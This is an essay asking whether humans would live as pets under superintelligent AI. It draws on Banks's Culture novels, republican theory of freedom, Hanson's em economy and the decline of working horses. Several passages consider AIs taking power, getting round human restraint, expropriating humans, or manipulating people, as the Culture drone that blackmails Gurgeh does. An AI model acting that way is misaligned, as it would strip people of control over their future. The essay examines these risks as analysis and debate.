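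In *The Player of Games* (1988), Gurgeh, a champion at board games who has grown bored, cheats in a match with the help of a small drone, which then blackmails him into accepting a mission from Contact. He travels for years to the empire of Azad, where an immensely complicated game decides who holds each office, including emperor. Gurgeh believes he is there to compete, but the Minds have sent him to bring the empire down. He plays well enough to threaten the Emperor. When somebody shoots at Gurgeh, a drone sent to help him reflects the shot, which kills the Emperor, and the empire then collapses. On the last page, Banks reveals to the reader, but not to Gurgeh, that the helpful drone was also the blackmailer.

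Gurgeh does something difficult that changes the lives of billions of people, and he does it very well, so he is not a pet in any ordinary sense. But he doesn't know the purpose of what he is doing, and he agreed to it because a machine had made sure he had no attractive alternative.

In *Excession* (1996), the Minds disagree about how to respond when an object from a far more advanced civilisation appears in space. One group wants to approach it with open curiosity. Another uses it as bait to lure the Affront, a cruel and warlike species, into a war they will lose, and the plan works. The epilogue, as Boucher and McAvan recount, reveals that the Minds have failed a test of whether they were fit to meet the object's makers.

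Human characters have love affairs and make journeys while this goes on, but they have almost no effect on it. Fetlińska, in *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series*, quotes the critic David Pattie, who says the main plot is "played out over their heads by the Minds". If the verdict means the Culture has missed its chance to join a higher civilisation, its humans have missed it too, and hardly any of them knew there was anything to decide.

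The Minds can also be badly wrong. Before the events of *Look to Windward* (2000), the Culture meddles in the politics of a people called the Chelgrians, hoping to weaken their caste system, and sets off a civil war. Roberts suggested to Banks that this showed a flaw in the Culture's practice of justifying its interventions by statistics. Banks replied that nobody gets it right every time, that the Culture admits its mistake, and that the lesson is added to the statistics and makes later interventions more cautious. That is a better record than many governments have, but the Minds are still judging their own work, since Banks mentions nobody outside the process who could have stopped them.

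### Are they pets?

Buterin thinks humans could end up as pets even in a world like the Culture. In his 2023 essay he grants that life there looks good on the surface, but says the Minds are completely in charge and the humans are their pawns. He finds even the serious jobs Banks gives humans contrived. He asked ChatGPT why the Minds don't do everything themselves and found its answers underwhelming.

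The novels are unrepresentative of life in the Culture, however. Banks told io9 that nearly all of the society's business is peaceful to the point of boredom, and that he wrote about the violent exceptions because they made better stories. Most citizens never meet an agent of Special Circumstances, let alone become one. The problem for these trillions of people is that the Minds have no job for them at all, whereas a pawn at least matters to the game.

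Banks's best-known remark on the subject is in the 1994 essay, where he wrote that humans on starships have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". He was describing crews, which ships don't need because a Mind runs its ship much as a brain runs a body. In a later interview, *In conversation with David Conyers* (2011), he applied the phrase more broadly to how humans stood in relation to the Minds, and added that humans also gave the Minds a reason to live and something to do. He also said that a human captain giving orders to a ship's AI would be as comical as a flea bossing a human about.

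Banks gave his longest answer in 2008, when a reader asked why the Minds don't abandon the humans. He replied that Minds find people interesting the way people find their pets interesting, and said, "We're their fish tank, their ant farm, their Sims." He supposed that such powerful, self-sufficient beings would need something to hold their attention on ordinary reality, and that they would feel tenderness towards weaker creatures, much as humans do towards children and animals. Buterin used a similar image as a warning when he asked 80,000 Hours whether humans would end up as video game characters.

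Even if the Minds need humans to keep them interested, it is hard to see how humans could use this as bargaining power. People can't easily stop being interesting in the way that workers can go on strike, and a Mind would probably find the attempt fascinating. The Minds also have other things to interest them. Banks's galaxy contains thousands of other intelligent species, and he called it an inexhaustibly interesting place for machines to explore.

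Banks did once give humans a skill that the Minds needed. *Consider Phlebas* features a few people called Referers, whose intuition about future events sometimes matches or beats that of the Minds. They barely appear again. When a reader asked why, in SFX's *Interview Iain M Banks, Part Two*, Banks called them one of his weaker inventions. He said it was silly to think that AIs couldn't do this for themselves after thousands of years, so the Minds had improved and the Referers were "no longer required".

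None of this put Banks off. A blog post called *Would you like to live in the Culture?* (2008) quotes him telling CNN that the Culture was his "secular heaven" and that he would absolutely live there. He gave the opposing case to his characters. Horza, who fights for the Idirans in *Consider Phlebas*, tells an agent of the Culture that her people are an evolutionary dead end, ruled by their machines. Banks said he had gone out of his way in that book to make the Culture look like the villains, but he admitted to Roberts that the Culture's views were more or less his own.

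So Banks accepted the comparison with pets and still wanted the life. His disagreement with Buterin is about how much it matters.

### Having nothing that needs doing

Rob Wiblin put Banks's side of the question to Buterin in their interview. Wiblin said he had enjoyed his childhood because his parents gave him a safe place to play, even though he didn't understand what they were doing. Going back to something like that might be a little embarrassing, but he could imagine getting used to it and having a good time. He said humanity would have built beings that could do all the work better, and its own work would be done.

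Buterin granted that people differ, but said many would rather live harshly as a lion than peacefully as a sheep. He pointed to people with tens of millions of dollars who don't retire, though they could afford to surround themselves with a simulation that made them feel like kings. Wiblin suspected that such people get more than their share of attention, because those who prefer a quiet life with their families don't make the news. The two agreed that it would be worth finding out what most people want.

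The millionaires are evidence that some people want challenge and achievement, but it is less clear that they want power over the future. The Culture can supply challenge in any quantity. Banks also accounted for the kings, since his megalomaniacs mostly end up in elaborate games, some so absorbing that players forget the outside world. Buterin's entrepreneurs might turn these games down because nothing in them is real. They could join Contact instead, but then they would be in Gurgeh's position.

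Nick Bostrom, whose definition of superintelligence Sparrow borrowed, wrote *Deep Utopia* (2024) about this problem. He distinguishes two ways people might become redundant. In shallow redundancy, machines do all the jobs and people fill their days with leisure. In deep redundancy, much of that leisure loses its point too. People go to the gym partly to get fit, but a pill could do that. They study to know things, but a machine might one day write the knowledge into their brains. Parents might find that a robot was better at raising their children.

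Bostrom thinks a good deal would survive even this. People could still feel pleasure, appreciate beautiful and interesting things, and do things for their own sake. They could also set themselves artificial goals, as golfers do. A golfer wants to get the ball in the hole by playing golf, so a machine that put it there would be no help. Some purposes also depend on other people, as when a bride wants her brother, rather than a better singer, to sing at her wedding.

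*Look to Windward* has a scene on the same theme. Ziller, a Chelgrian composer living on an Orbital, asks its Hub whether it could write music as good as his, and it says it could. When he asks why he should compose at all, the Hub replies that mountaineers who struggle up to a summit and find a party that came by aircraft don't usually conclude that they should have stayed at home. Banks made a similar point about amateurs when he told Roberts that people in the Culture make art because they enjoy it, not to prove how brilliant they are, since they know that almost any Mind could do it better. Ziller still has some doubts about the Culture. Elsewhere in the book, he observes that its people have carefully removed every danger from their lives and then gone to great trouble to invent false ones.

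This largely answers the complaint that life in the Culture would be empty. Many retired people live happily on golf, grandchildren and choir practice. But it doesn't address Buterin's deeper objection that people would have no say over the wider future. Someone with a busy life and a close family could still depend on the machines' goodwill.

### The kindly master

Sparrow argues that living at another's mercy is bad in itself. This argument relies on Pettit's claim that people are unfree if someone has the power to interfere with them, even if that power is never used.

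Pettit's central example is a slave whose kind owner never beats the slave or gives an unwelcome order. Pettit argues that freedom must require more than having nobody get in your way, because otherwise this slave would be as free as anyone else, which he thinks is absurd. The slave still has to watch the owner's moods, laugh at the owner's jokes and hope that the heir will be kind too. In a later book, *Just Freedom* (2014), Pettit used the example of Nora, the heroine of Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband adores her and indulges nearly all her wishes, but under the law of the time he could have refused any of them.

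Sparrow sees some merit in the idea that a friendly AI could leave people free by acting only as an executive, asking them what they wanted and then carrying it out. But people would also need a way to stop the AI when it failed to persuade them. Writers on superintelligence all assume that it could get round any human attempt to restrain it, so the AI would obey only for as long as it wished to.

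Sparrow also applies a test from Pettit for domination in daily life, which is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. He expects humans to fail it, because they would have the same reason to pander to AIs that dogs and cats have to please the people who feed them.

The Culture's citizens seem to pass Pettit's test. They tease drones, argue with ships and ignore a good deal of advice. Banks thought the Minds made it easier for people to enjoy their pleasures with a clear conscience. Yet the Mind that runs the Orbital in *Look to Windward* says of its kind, "We are close to gods, and on the far side." Pettit's test assumes that people have an accurate sense of where they stand. After several generations of kindness, the citizens might forget that the Minds have a master's power over them, and they would then look the Minds in the eye cheerfully.

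The philosopher Matthew Kramer doesn't accept that unused power makes people unfree. His 2008 essay "Liberty and Domination" imagines a giant so strong and clever that he could rule his whole community, but who hates the idea and goes to live alone in the hills. Kramer denies that the neighbours are any less free because of him. He argues that freedom depends on how likely it is that someone will interfere, and that a kind slave-owner is worrying because real slave-owners so often interfere.

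Pettit replies to this way of thinking in a 2011 article on Isaiah Berlin. Berlin had pointed out that prisoners can't free themselves by losing the desire to go out. If they could, the cure for imprisonment would be to want less. Pettit argues that prisoners can't free themselves by charming the jailer either, even if charm makes it very likely that the door will open, because they have only changed the jailer's mood. This fits the Culture closely. On Banks's account, humans owe their position to the Minds finding them fascinating and rather touching, so they have charmed the jailer without trying to.

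The two philosophers would give different verdicts on a perfectly reliable Mind. For a real one, the distance between them may be small, because Kramer's neighbours have to know that the giant is gentle. Suppose that a Hub has one chance in a thousand of turning against its residents in any given year. That sounds safe. Over a life of 400 years the risk is

1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 33 percent.

To bring it below 1 percent, the yearly chance would have to be less than about one in 40,000, and no human could check this by examining the Hub. People who reject Pettit's theory could still want a way to remove the Hub as insurance.

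Sparrow concludes that if superintelligence is a real prospect, people who care about freedom have a strong reason to halt the research that leads to it. A defender of the Culture can answer that freedom is one good among several. Most people who have ever lived were poor, often ill and subject to a landlord or official, and many of them might readily have accepted life under a kind Hub instead. Sparrow allows that there could be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pet, but he insists that they should see the offer as a threat.

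### What difference many masters make

With several masters, the effect on people's safety depends on how many of them it takes to do harm.

Suppose that each AI has a 5 percent chance, over some long period, of turning against people. Under one AI the risk is 5 percent. Now suppose there are ten, and that each turns or stays friendly independently of the rest. If any one of them can do great damage before the others react, the risk rises to

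1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 percent.

If harm requires at least six of the ten to join in, the risk falls to about three in a million. Ten masters can therefore be eight times as dangerous as one or thousands of times safer, depending on how many it takes to cause harm. If all ten would turn against humans together, as AIs trained alike might, the risk stays at 5 percent.

The Culture seems closer to the safe arrangement, since no Mind could mistreat an Orbital full of people for long without others noticing. *Excession* gives some support to this, because the plot against the Affront doesn't stay secret once a few suspicious ships begin comparing notes. But the ships investigate on their own initiative and by their own standards, and no citizen could have ordered them to continue if they had lost interest.

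For the same reason, even a risk of three in a million would not satisfy Pettit. If ten AIs must agree before they can harm people, the ten together hold the power that one held before. Robert Nozick made this point with a story in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A slave's master becomes steadily kinder, then hands over his authority to his 10,000 other slaves, who vote on what this one may do. Eventually they let the slave vote with them. Nozick asks when it stopped being the story of a slave. Humans in the Culture are in an unusual version of the slave's position, because they have most of the votes but the Minds control all the machinery.

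Whether a group of AIs counts as a master is debatable. In "The Impossibility of Republican Freedom" (2017), Thomas Simpson objected that nobody could be free on Pettit's definition, since enough of one's neighbours could always gang up. Frank Lovett and Pettit replied that people who merely might combine do not yet form a power that dominates anyone. This seems right for human neighbours, because organising a mob takes time and effort, and someone usually reveals the plan. But AIs could agree on a common policy in less than a second, so the difficulty of coordinating would hardly protect people from them.

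People in the Culture have one way to make the AIs compete for them, which is to move to another Orbital. A Hub that enjoys human company has some reason to keep its residents happy if they can leave, and other Hubs have some reason to welcome them. This gives people a little bargaining power, but they would lose it if the Hubs agreed on a common policy or if none of them cared for company. They can also choose only among masters, like a slave who may pick a new owner every year and is probably treated better for it, but must still have an owner.

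### Citizens who need help

If AIs are going to be more powerful than people whatever happens, it makes sense to ask what the stronger party owes the weaker. Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka ask this about animals in *Zoopolis* (2011). They argue that dogs, cows and other domestic animals should be citizens alongside people, because humans brought them into their society and made them dependent on it. They reject the view of some animal rights advocates that keeping domestic animals is so wrong that people should let them die out.

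They mean this fairly literally. A citizen has a right to live in the country and can't be sent away, has its interests counted when the state decides what is good for the public, and has some part in shaping the rules. The last of these is the hardest to apply to an animal such as a cow, so Donaldson and Kymlicka draw on work about people with severe intellectual disabilities. These people can often express what they want to someone who knows them well, and they take part in decisions through that person. They are still considered citizens even though they need this help. Animals would also get medical care and a fair share of public space, would do only work that they enjoyed and could stop, and would have representatives wherever officials made decisions that affected them.

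The comparison with disability also improves on Wiblin's comparison with childhood. Children grow up, and good parents prepare them to leave. Parents who kept a healthy child dependent until forty would have done something wrong, however pleasant the home. Humans might never become the equals of superintelligences, so an adult who will always need help is a closer match. Many such adults live well and have rights that their carers must respect.

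This kind of citizenship would give people living under AIs a right to stay where they are, even if an AI had a better use for the land or the sunlight. Their interests would count in every large decision, and each person might have an AI interpreter to explain the choices and argue on their behalf. Humans can say what they want and complain if the interpreter gets it wrong, which would make them much easier to represent than cows but also harder to satisfy.

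*Zoopolis* contains a second model that might suit some people better. Donaldson and Kymlicka propose that wild animals should have sovereignty, meaning territory of their own in which humans may not settle and should seldom interfere. People living in a human territory on these terms would govern themselves and make their own mistakes. They would probably have worse hospitals than their neighbours, and they would rely on the AIs outside to respect the border.

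Like the laws that protect a house dog, both models depend on the stronger party for enforcement, so people would keep their rights only as long as enough AIs upheld them. Legal status would still be useful, even though the AIs could abolish it. A well-meaning AI could learn from it what its duties to people are, and other AIs would have an agreed way to recognize that something had gone wrong. It may also mean that a change of policy needs an open decision by many parties, so that a single Hub couldn't simply stop looking after people.

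The Culture's humans already have much of this. They can live where they like, they have equal votes, and someone will usually help them be heard. But the Culture relies on manners, so a Hub that ignored them would not be violating any written right. A real society like it could add such a right and make the Minds of other Orbitals responsible for enforcing it whenever a resident complained.

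## Hanson's Age of Em: humans living on what they own

Citizens of the Culture own very little and depend on the Minds' good nature. The economist Robin Hanson imagined humans in a more secure position, as legal owners of much of a machine economy. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) is the most detailed forecast anyone has made of a competitive world of artificial minds, and it covers even the cooling pipes and swear words.

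An em, short for emulation, is an uploaded human mind. Engineers would make one by scanning a person's brain in fine detail and running a model with the same connections. The em would keep that person's memories and habits. In Gizmodo's *What Will Life Be Like When Digital Brains Outnumber Humans*, Hanson says it could argue for its own consciousness as well as the original person could. A typical em would run a thousand times as fast as a human brain, and most ems would be copies of the few hundred most productive people.

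Hanson expected ems within a century or so, before other kinds of AI were halfway to human ability. That order now looks wrong, because trained AI has advanced very quickly and nobody has emulated a human brain. Millidge thinks trained AIs are more likely to populate a world like Hanson's, and that the difference will eventually stop mattering. Hanson's economics requires only that minds be cheap to copy, but his case for human safety depends more on ems being copies of people.

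### Why wages fall and growth speeds up

Suppose it costs $2,000 a year to run an em, and a good programmer earns $100,000. The first copy of a good programmer earns its owner a large profit, so people make more copies. Each new copy has to undercut the others to find work, and copying stays profitable until the wage is not far above $2,000. Hanson expects almost all wages to settle within about a factor of four of the cost of running an em. Ems can live on this because they need no food and their virtual homes can be as luxurious as they like. Humans with rent to pay can't, so they leave the workforce.

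Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) gives an example of how far employers might go. A hospital could let an em surgeon have one good night's sleep and save a copy. Whenever the working surgeon got tired, the hospital would delete it and start the rested copy again, without ever allowing another night's sleep.

The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years. Its growth is limited partly by the two decades it takes to raise and train a worker. An em economy could manufacture workers as fast as computers. Hanson estimates the new doubling time in two ways. Today's factories could probably reproduce their own equipment in a few weeks to a few months. If the next era speeds up growth by as much as farming and industry did, the economy would double every week to every month. He settles on a month, which would make the economy about 4,000 times larger in a year.

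The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib in 2016, called this the book's craziest claim. He expects hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning rules to natural resources, and would be amazed if ems even doubled the growth rate. Hanson replied that the same reasoning would have ruled out the jump from farming to industry. For humans, the exact growth rate matters less than who keeps the gains.

Humans as a group start out owning everything the em economy grows from, including land, shares and patents. They all have to retire, but they get rich quickly, and they live far from the few hot, crowded cities where ems work. Their wealth keeps growing, but their share of the total falls. Hanson thinks ems would feel grateful to humans but wouldn't respect them. He gives humans little space in the book because, he told Caplan, very little happens to them. The em era lasts only a year or two of ordinary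 time, and he doesn't know what comes next.

### Why ems might not rob the retired

We don't kill pensioners and take their savings, partly out of affection and partly, Hanson argues, because doing so would threaten the legal and financial system that protects everyone else's savings. He expects a mind to become inflexible after a few centuries of its own experience, so ems would also retire and live on what they owned. If humans and ems used the same courts and banks, ems could hardly cancel human property without making their own less secure.

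Hanson had made a similar argument in *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He wrote that people choosing a foreign country to retire to would care much less about the inhabitants' values than about low prices, good company and protection from theft. He thinks people should likewise worry less about giving robots the right values and more about sharing good laws with them.

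A balance of power among AIs could also protect human property, which Buterin's argument leaves out. An all-powerful AI would have no use for property law, and Millidge notes that people would then own things only at its whim. But a dozen AIs that can't overpower one another would need rules for who owns which data centre. If the same rules cover human property, people benefit because the AIs have their own reasons to maintain them.

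Guive Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, has extended the argument to AIs that aren't copies of anyone. In *The case for AI property rights*, he proposes letting AIs own property so that they would have something to lose by rebelling. He defended the idea on the podcast AXRP, in *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan, 2026). He said the other 49 states could change the Constitution and take the property in Alaska, which is worth something like a trillion dollars. He thinks they don't because everyone would then wonder who was next. He also cited Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated most of the land and factories and industrial output fell by 80 percent.

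The Russian example is of limited use because the country was also fighting a civil war, and the Bolsheviks were taking property from people who produced things. Filan objected that property rights are valuable because they encourage useful work, so AIs would lose little by robbing humans who did none.

Assadi replied that few AIs would want a rule that let others seize the property of owners who had stopped being useful. If weak, middling and strong AIs all work today, better models will eventually replace the weak ones, which will then live on their savings, just like the humans. Even if the strong AIs never became obsolete, they might employ weaker ones that would strike or demand higher wages if their own savings were in danger. Filan pointed out that, unlike human conquerors, the strong AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi thought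 the weaker AIs might blow up their data centre first.

This argument depends on AIs seeing that they could end up in the humans' position. They might not if their makers could keep upgrading old AIs so that none ever had to retire. They might also agree on a rule that protected all AIs but not humans. A weak AI would fear that rule only if it suspected that those who excluded humans would soon exclude some AIs too. It might not suspect this, since human societies have often kept strict property law at home while breaking treaties with outsiders. Following Hanson's advice to mix human and em institutions would make it harder to exclude only humans. If a human pension fund and an em pension fund held the same shares through the same bank, it would be difficult to rob the human fund without alarming the ems who depended on the other.

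AIs could steal from humans more slowly, which might alarm nobody. For example, they could put a special tax on owners who had never held a job and raise it a little every year.

Speed is another problem. Caplan observed that ems would live through millennia in one human year. If each generation of ems had a 0.5 percent chance of robbing humanity, he calculated, the risk would be around 40 percent a year. That assumes about a hundred generations:

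1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39 percent.

At Hanson's typical speed, an em experiences a thousand years in one human year, or ten careers of a century each. Counting each career as a generation lowers the risk to 5 percent, which is still very high for a single human year.

Hanson answered that he had offered only "a reasonable hope" and could guarantee little. He may also care less than his readers do whether biological humans survive. According to Econlib, when Caplan asked him to score possible futures from 0 to 10, Hanson gave 5 to a future that reaches the em stage and 4.9 to one in which biological humans go extinct a year later.

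### Getting richer while owning less

Even if nobody steals anything, people could lose most of their influence. Suppose that humans start with 90 percent of all wealth and AIs with 10 percent, and that both earn 30 percent a year. The AIs reinvest everything. Humans spend 5 percent of their wealth each year and lose another 3 percent through fees, bad investments and deals with better-informed AIs, so their wealth grows by 22 percent. After t years,

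human wealth ÷ AI wealth = 9 × (1.22 ÷ 1.30)ᵗ.

| Year | Human wealth (start = 1) | Human share of all wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 90% |
| 25 | 144 | 65% |
| 50 | about 20,000 | 27% |
| 100 | about 430 million | 1.5% |

The AIs overtake humans in about year 35. In year 50, people are about 20,000 times richer than at the start and hold roughly a quarter of the total wealth.

These people spend extravagantly, since someone who began with $500,000 and spent 5 percent of their wealth each year would be spending about $520 million a year by year 50. If people spent so little that only the 3 percent losses mattered, they would still hold 74 percent of all wealth after fifty years and 47 percent after a hundred. Spending less would help a great deal, but only if the losses stayed small.

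*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Millidge, 2024) gives reasons to think they wouldn't. Before the Industrial Revolution, landed aristocrats owned nearly all the capital and controlled politics. Factories and railways needed enormous investment, so the aristocrats seemed well placed to own those too. Yet within a century or two they had become minor figures, in many countries without violence.

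One reason is that the most valuable kind of capital changed. Most of the growth came from new firms, which were hard to invest in early and often expanded out of their own profits. Landowners also knew what a field would yield but not what a factory on it would earn, so they couldn't set a rent that captured all the gain. Today's owners might do no better with new kinds of capital that AIs invent.

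Millidge adds that small losses compound. If newcomers take 1 percent of the original owners' share in each round of growth, that share halves in 69 rounds. Hanson's economy doubles every month, so if each doubling is one round, this would take nearly six years. If newcomers take 10 percent per round, the original owners have 8 percent of their starting share left after two years.

People can also own a company without running it. Caplan thought the humans in Hanson's world would be ultimately in charge, like the majority shareholders of General Motors, who don't assemble cars themselves. In the comments, Hanson asked readers to consider how much control shareholders have over public companies. Managers know far more about a business than its investors do, and Millidge expects that gap to widen when the managers are AIs. At the typical em speed in Hanson's scenario, an em chief executive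 would live through a thousand years between annual shareholders' meetings.

One advantage of a shrinking share is that it makes people less worth robbing. In the example, AIs that took everything from humans at the start would gain as much as from almost nine years of growth. After fifty years the theft would be worth about fifteen months of growth, and after a hundred years about three weeks. The temptation is therefore greatest early on, when people are also best able to resist. The temptation would last longer if people held something that AIs particularly needed, such as land near a power source.

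### Should AIs own anything?

The calculation assumes that AIs can own wealth. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay published around New Year 2026, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel treat AIs as property instead. They argue that capital has so far needed workers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, and extra hammers make hands more valuable. Once machines can do everything, that limit disappears and nearly all income goes to whoever owns the machines. Humanity loses nothing to the AIs, but the richest and most patient savers gradually end up with almost everything.

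So keeping human wealth safe conflicts with keeping it large. Assadi's protection works only if AIs have property of their own to worry about, but the human share shrinks because AIs own and save property.

Millidge wants humanity to keep AIs from becoming independent owners by preventing them from copying themselves, trading and supporting themselves without human oversight. Hanson would rather let them become owners. In a recent post on Overcoming Bias, he compares plans to control AI permanently with the old claim that freed slaves would kill everyone. He thinks AIs, like children, may need discipline while they are young but should eventually be free. A reader objected that AIs, unlike children, could become unimaginably smarter than us.

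The legal scholar Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, co-author of the paper on the polarity problem, argue that giving AIs rights would make humans safer. *AI Rights for Human Safety* contends that under present law, humans and AIs would each do best by disabling or destroying the other. If AIs could make contracts, own property and sue, the two sides could build a relationship through many small trades. Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to want human labour, for instance to maintain data centres, whereas Assadi's argument is meant to work even if people have no labour worth buying.

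Filan wondered why anyone would pay to build an AI that kept its own wages. One compromise they discussed is for the developer to keep part of what the AI earns, perhaps 10 percent. If that money went to the public, it could stop the human share from shrinking towards zero, because it would grow with the AI economy. But the AIs would have to keep paying it long after they became the stronger party.

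### People who own nothing

Humanity can be rich on average while many people have nothing. According to Trammell and Patel, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42 percent own no shares. The poorer half of the population has about half its wealth in housing, which doesn't help produce robots, computers or energy. Poor countries would have trouble too, because they have been catching up by combining imported machines with underused workers, and that method fails once machines can run without workers.

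In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (Klein 2016), Hanson said that everyone should have assets or insurance in place beforehand, because the change could happen within five years once it began. At 22 percent annual growth, $1,000 becomes about $21 million in fifty years, so a government could make every citizen an owner with a modest early grant, as long as it acted while it still controlled the tax system. It would also have to protect people from their own mistakes, since anyone who lost the grant could not earn it back. Trammell and Patel suggest the law might have to limit how fast people spend their capital.

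They also propose a steeply progressive tax on capital, but admit that owners could move their investments abroad. If interest rates were 5 percent, an investor who put all new money into the lower-taxed of two countries would need about a decade to have twice as much there as in the other. If rates were 100 percent, it would take a year. Governments would therefore have to cooperate closely to tax capital, and a country that attracted enough of it might soon be too strong for the others to punish.

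People without capital might try to live outside the machine economy. A commenter on Overcoming Bias suggests that they could farm and trade with one another, but they would need land first. Otherwise they would depend on charity or the state. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warns that society has less incentive to care about people once machines have replaced their labour.

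Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes a hopeful version, in which the world becomes like a much richer and more unequal Norway. Everyone would have a high standard of living, but people without much capital could not affect the wider world. They would be like pets, although their keepers might be other humans.

### Who would enforce the law?

Humans can live on what they own only if someone enforces their property rights. The technology analyst Ben Thompson doubts that AIs could dominate everything while property law stayed as it is, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. Hanson and Assadi would answer that the AIs would enforce the law because they needed it themselves. A woman whose farm had been stolen could then take her case to a court run by AIs, and AI police would evict the thief. A dog has no such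 legal recourse. But the AIs would also decide whether to change the law, and she would have little influence over their decision.

Trammell and Patel suggest that people no longer needed for production might still have another source of power, the ability to cause serious damage. They could deliberately keep that ability in order to have a say in how laws are made. The essay compares this to office workers going to the gym for the fitness their ancestors got from physical work. Assadi likewise notes that insurgents have often made victory hard for much stronger opponents.

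This would give people bargaining power that didn't depend on having a job, but it would also be dangerous. A person who could threaten AIs with an engineered virus would endanger their human neighbours far more, since machines don't catch diseases. The AIs might also decide that disarming people was easier than bargaining with them.

### The five questions for owners

Owners could buy food, medicine and companionship for as long as the economy and its laws lasted. They would have to find their own purpose in life, as wealthy retired people do now.

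It would be hard for a single AI to cut off humans who live on their capital, because a bank that cheated its human customers would worry its AI customers too. A large coalition of AIs could do it by changing the law. People with no capital could lose their support much more easily, through a cut in welfare.

Owners could refuse most things, since they wouldn't need a job. They would also have somewhere to live, because Hanson expects ems to leave most of the Earth to humans, "at least for a while". He suggests teaching children to be willing to emigrate to the em civilisation, but employers there would mostly want copies of a few hundred people and have little use for the average immigrant.

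Parents would decide for themselves whether to have children. Hanson's forecast gives ems no reason to breed humans for docility, the way people have bred dogs. But money would matter more in that decision than it does now, because a child who could never earn wages would depend on an inheritance, and each sibling would reduce the child's share.

Owners would have a large say over the wider future at first, but it would shrink with their share of wealth. Millidge expects people's political power on Earth to outlast their economic power, which might give them several decades to use it. One reader argues in a comment on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that a peaceful decline need not be troubling if AIs deserve to inherit the future as human children do. People who accepted this might be content with the outcome, but with humans holding 1.5 percent of the world's wealth,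 anyone who objected would have little power to change it.

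## Horses and dogs: what happened to animals that humans kept

Horses and dogs have lived for thousands of years on terms set by a more capable species, so their history is some of the best evidence about how such a species treats the animals it keeps. Horses' work lost most of its value in the first half of the twentieth century, and they had no property to live on, as some humans would if nobody wanted to buy their work. Dogs have fared better because people like their company.

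### From work to recreation

In 1915 the United States had about 26.5 million horses and mules, or roughly one for every four people. By 1960 it had 3.1 million, according to *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby, 2007).

| Year | Horses and mules (millions) |
|---|---|
| 1900 | 21.5 |
| 1915 | 26.5 |
| 1930 | 18.9 |
| 1940 | 13.9 |
| 1950 | 7.6 |
| 1960 | 3.1 |

This is a fall of 88 percent in 45 years. The same fall would reduce the human population from today's eight billion to under one billion.

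Machines had been taking over horses' jobs since long before 1915 without reducing the number of horses. The essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history* gives the example of canals, where a horse could pull about fifty times as much as on a road. Cheaper transport attracted so much more freight that total demand for horses did not fall. Railways then put most long-distance coaches out of business. In early 1830, 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester, and by 1833 there was one. But people and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

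The petrol engine could eventually do nearly everything a horse did. In 1915 a tractor company assured farmers in a sales booklet that they would always need some horses for light jobs. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) reported that the animals still at work did mostly pull light equipment, such as planters and cultivators. But two thirds of the farms that used them in 1956 did so on fewer than ten days a year. Tractors already outnumbered horses and mules by 4.69 million to 4.1 million in the 1954 farm census (Southeast AgNet, 2026).

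Many farmers kept their old horses after buying a tractor, partly out of attachment. In 1940 only 6 percent of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms went to federally inspected slaughterhouses. Csorba found that the figure had risen to 49 percent by 1956, and that most of the meat went to dogs and cats.

Horse numbers have recovered somewhat since then because people enjoy riding. The size of the recovery is uncertain because official farm surveys miss horses kept in back gardens and suburban stables. In the early 2000s the farm census counted 3.75 million horses and their relatives, while an industry survey estimated 9.2 million horses. The American Horse Council's *2023 Economic Impact Study* gives the industry's latest estimate, 6.65 million. The study values traditional work at $6.4 billion a year, compared with more than $36 billion each for racing, recreation and competition.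 USDA's *Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population, 2015* (2017) found that 47 percent of places with at least five horses, donkeys or mules kept them mainly for pleasure, and 25 percent mainly for farm or ranch work.

Animals that people keep for pleasure are vulnerable to changes in their keepers' fortunes, however the animals themselves behave. The American Horse Council Foundation's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024) shows that new registrations in eleven American breed groups fell by 47 percent between 2006 and 2011, a period that included a severe recession.

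### Worth less than their keep

The economist Wassily Leontief predicted in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983) that people's role in production would shrink as the horse's had. He had already pointed out that such a decline would not be visible in ordinary statistics beforehand. If a farm harvests 100 tons with 20 horses, it produces 5 tons per horse. If tractors then replace all but two horses and the harvest stays the same, it produces 50 tons per horse. The remaining horses appear ten times as productive, even though the farmer is about to sell them.

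The economic historian Gregory Clark explained the horse's disappearance in terms of wages. In a passage that appears in Transport Geography's *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, he calls the horse a type of employee and notes that the number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, long after the Industrial Revolution. Clark argues that employers would have kept using all of them at a low enough wage, but that wage would not have paid for their feed.

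Some economists reply that people will always have work because of comparative advantage. A worker has a comparative advantage in the job where using that worker means giving up the least of something else. Even a worker who is worse at everything has one. The essay on horse employment shows why this didn't save the horse:

| In one day | Acres ploughed | Ton-miles of freight carried | Freight given up per acre |
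|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Tractor | 5 | 50 | 10 |

The tractor is better at both ploughing and hauling, but the horse gives up less freight for each acre it ploughs. A farmer with three acres to plough should therefore use the horse for one of them, so the tractor can carry another 10 ton-miles. So far, the theory of comparative advantage is correct that the horse still has work.

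Whether the farmer keeps the horse depends on prices. If the horse costs $1 a day to keep and hauls 10 ton-miles of freight a day at 20 cents per ton-mile, it brings in $2 a day and is worth keeping. If better lorries cut the price of freight to 5 cents per ton-mile, the horse brings in only 50 cents a day, and the farmer loses money by keeping it even though its comparative advantage has not changed.

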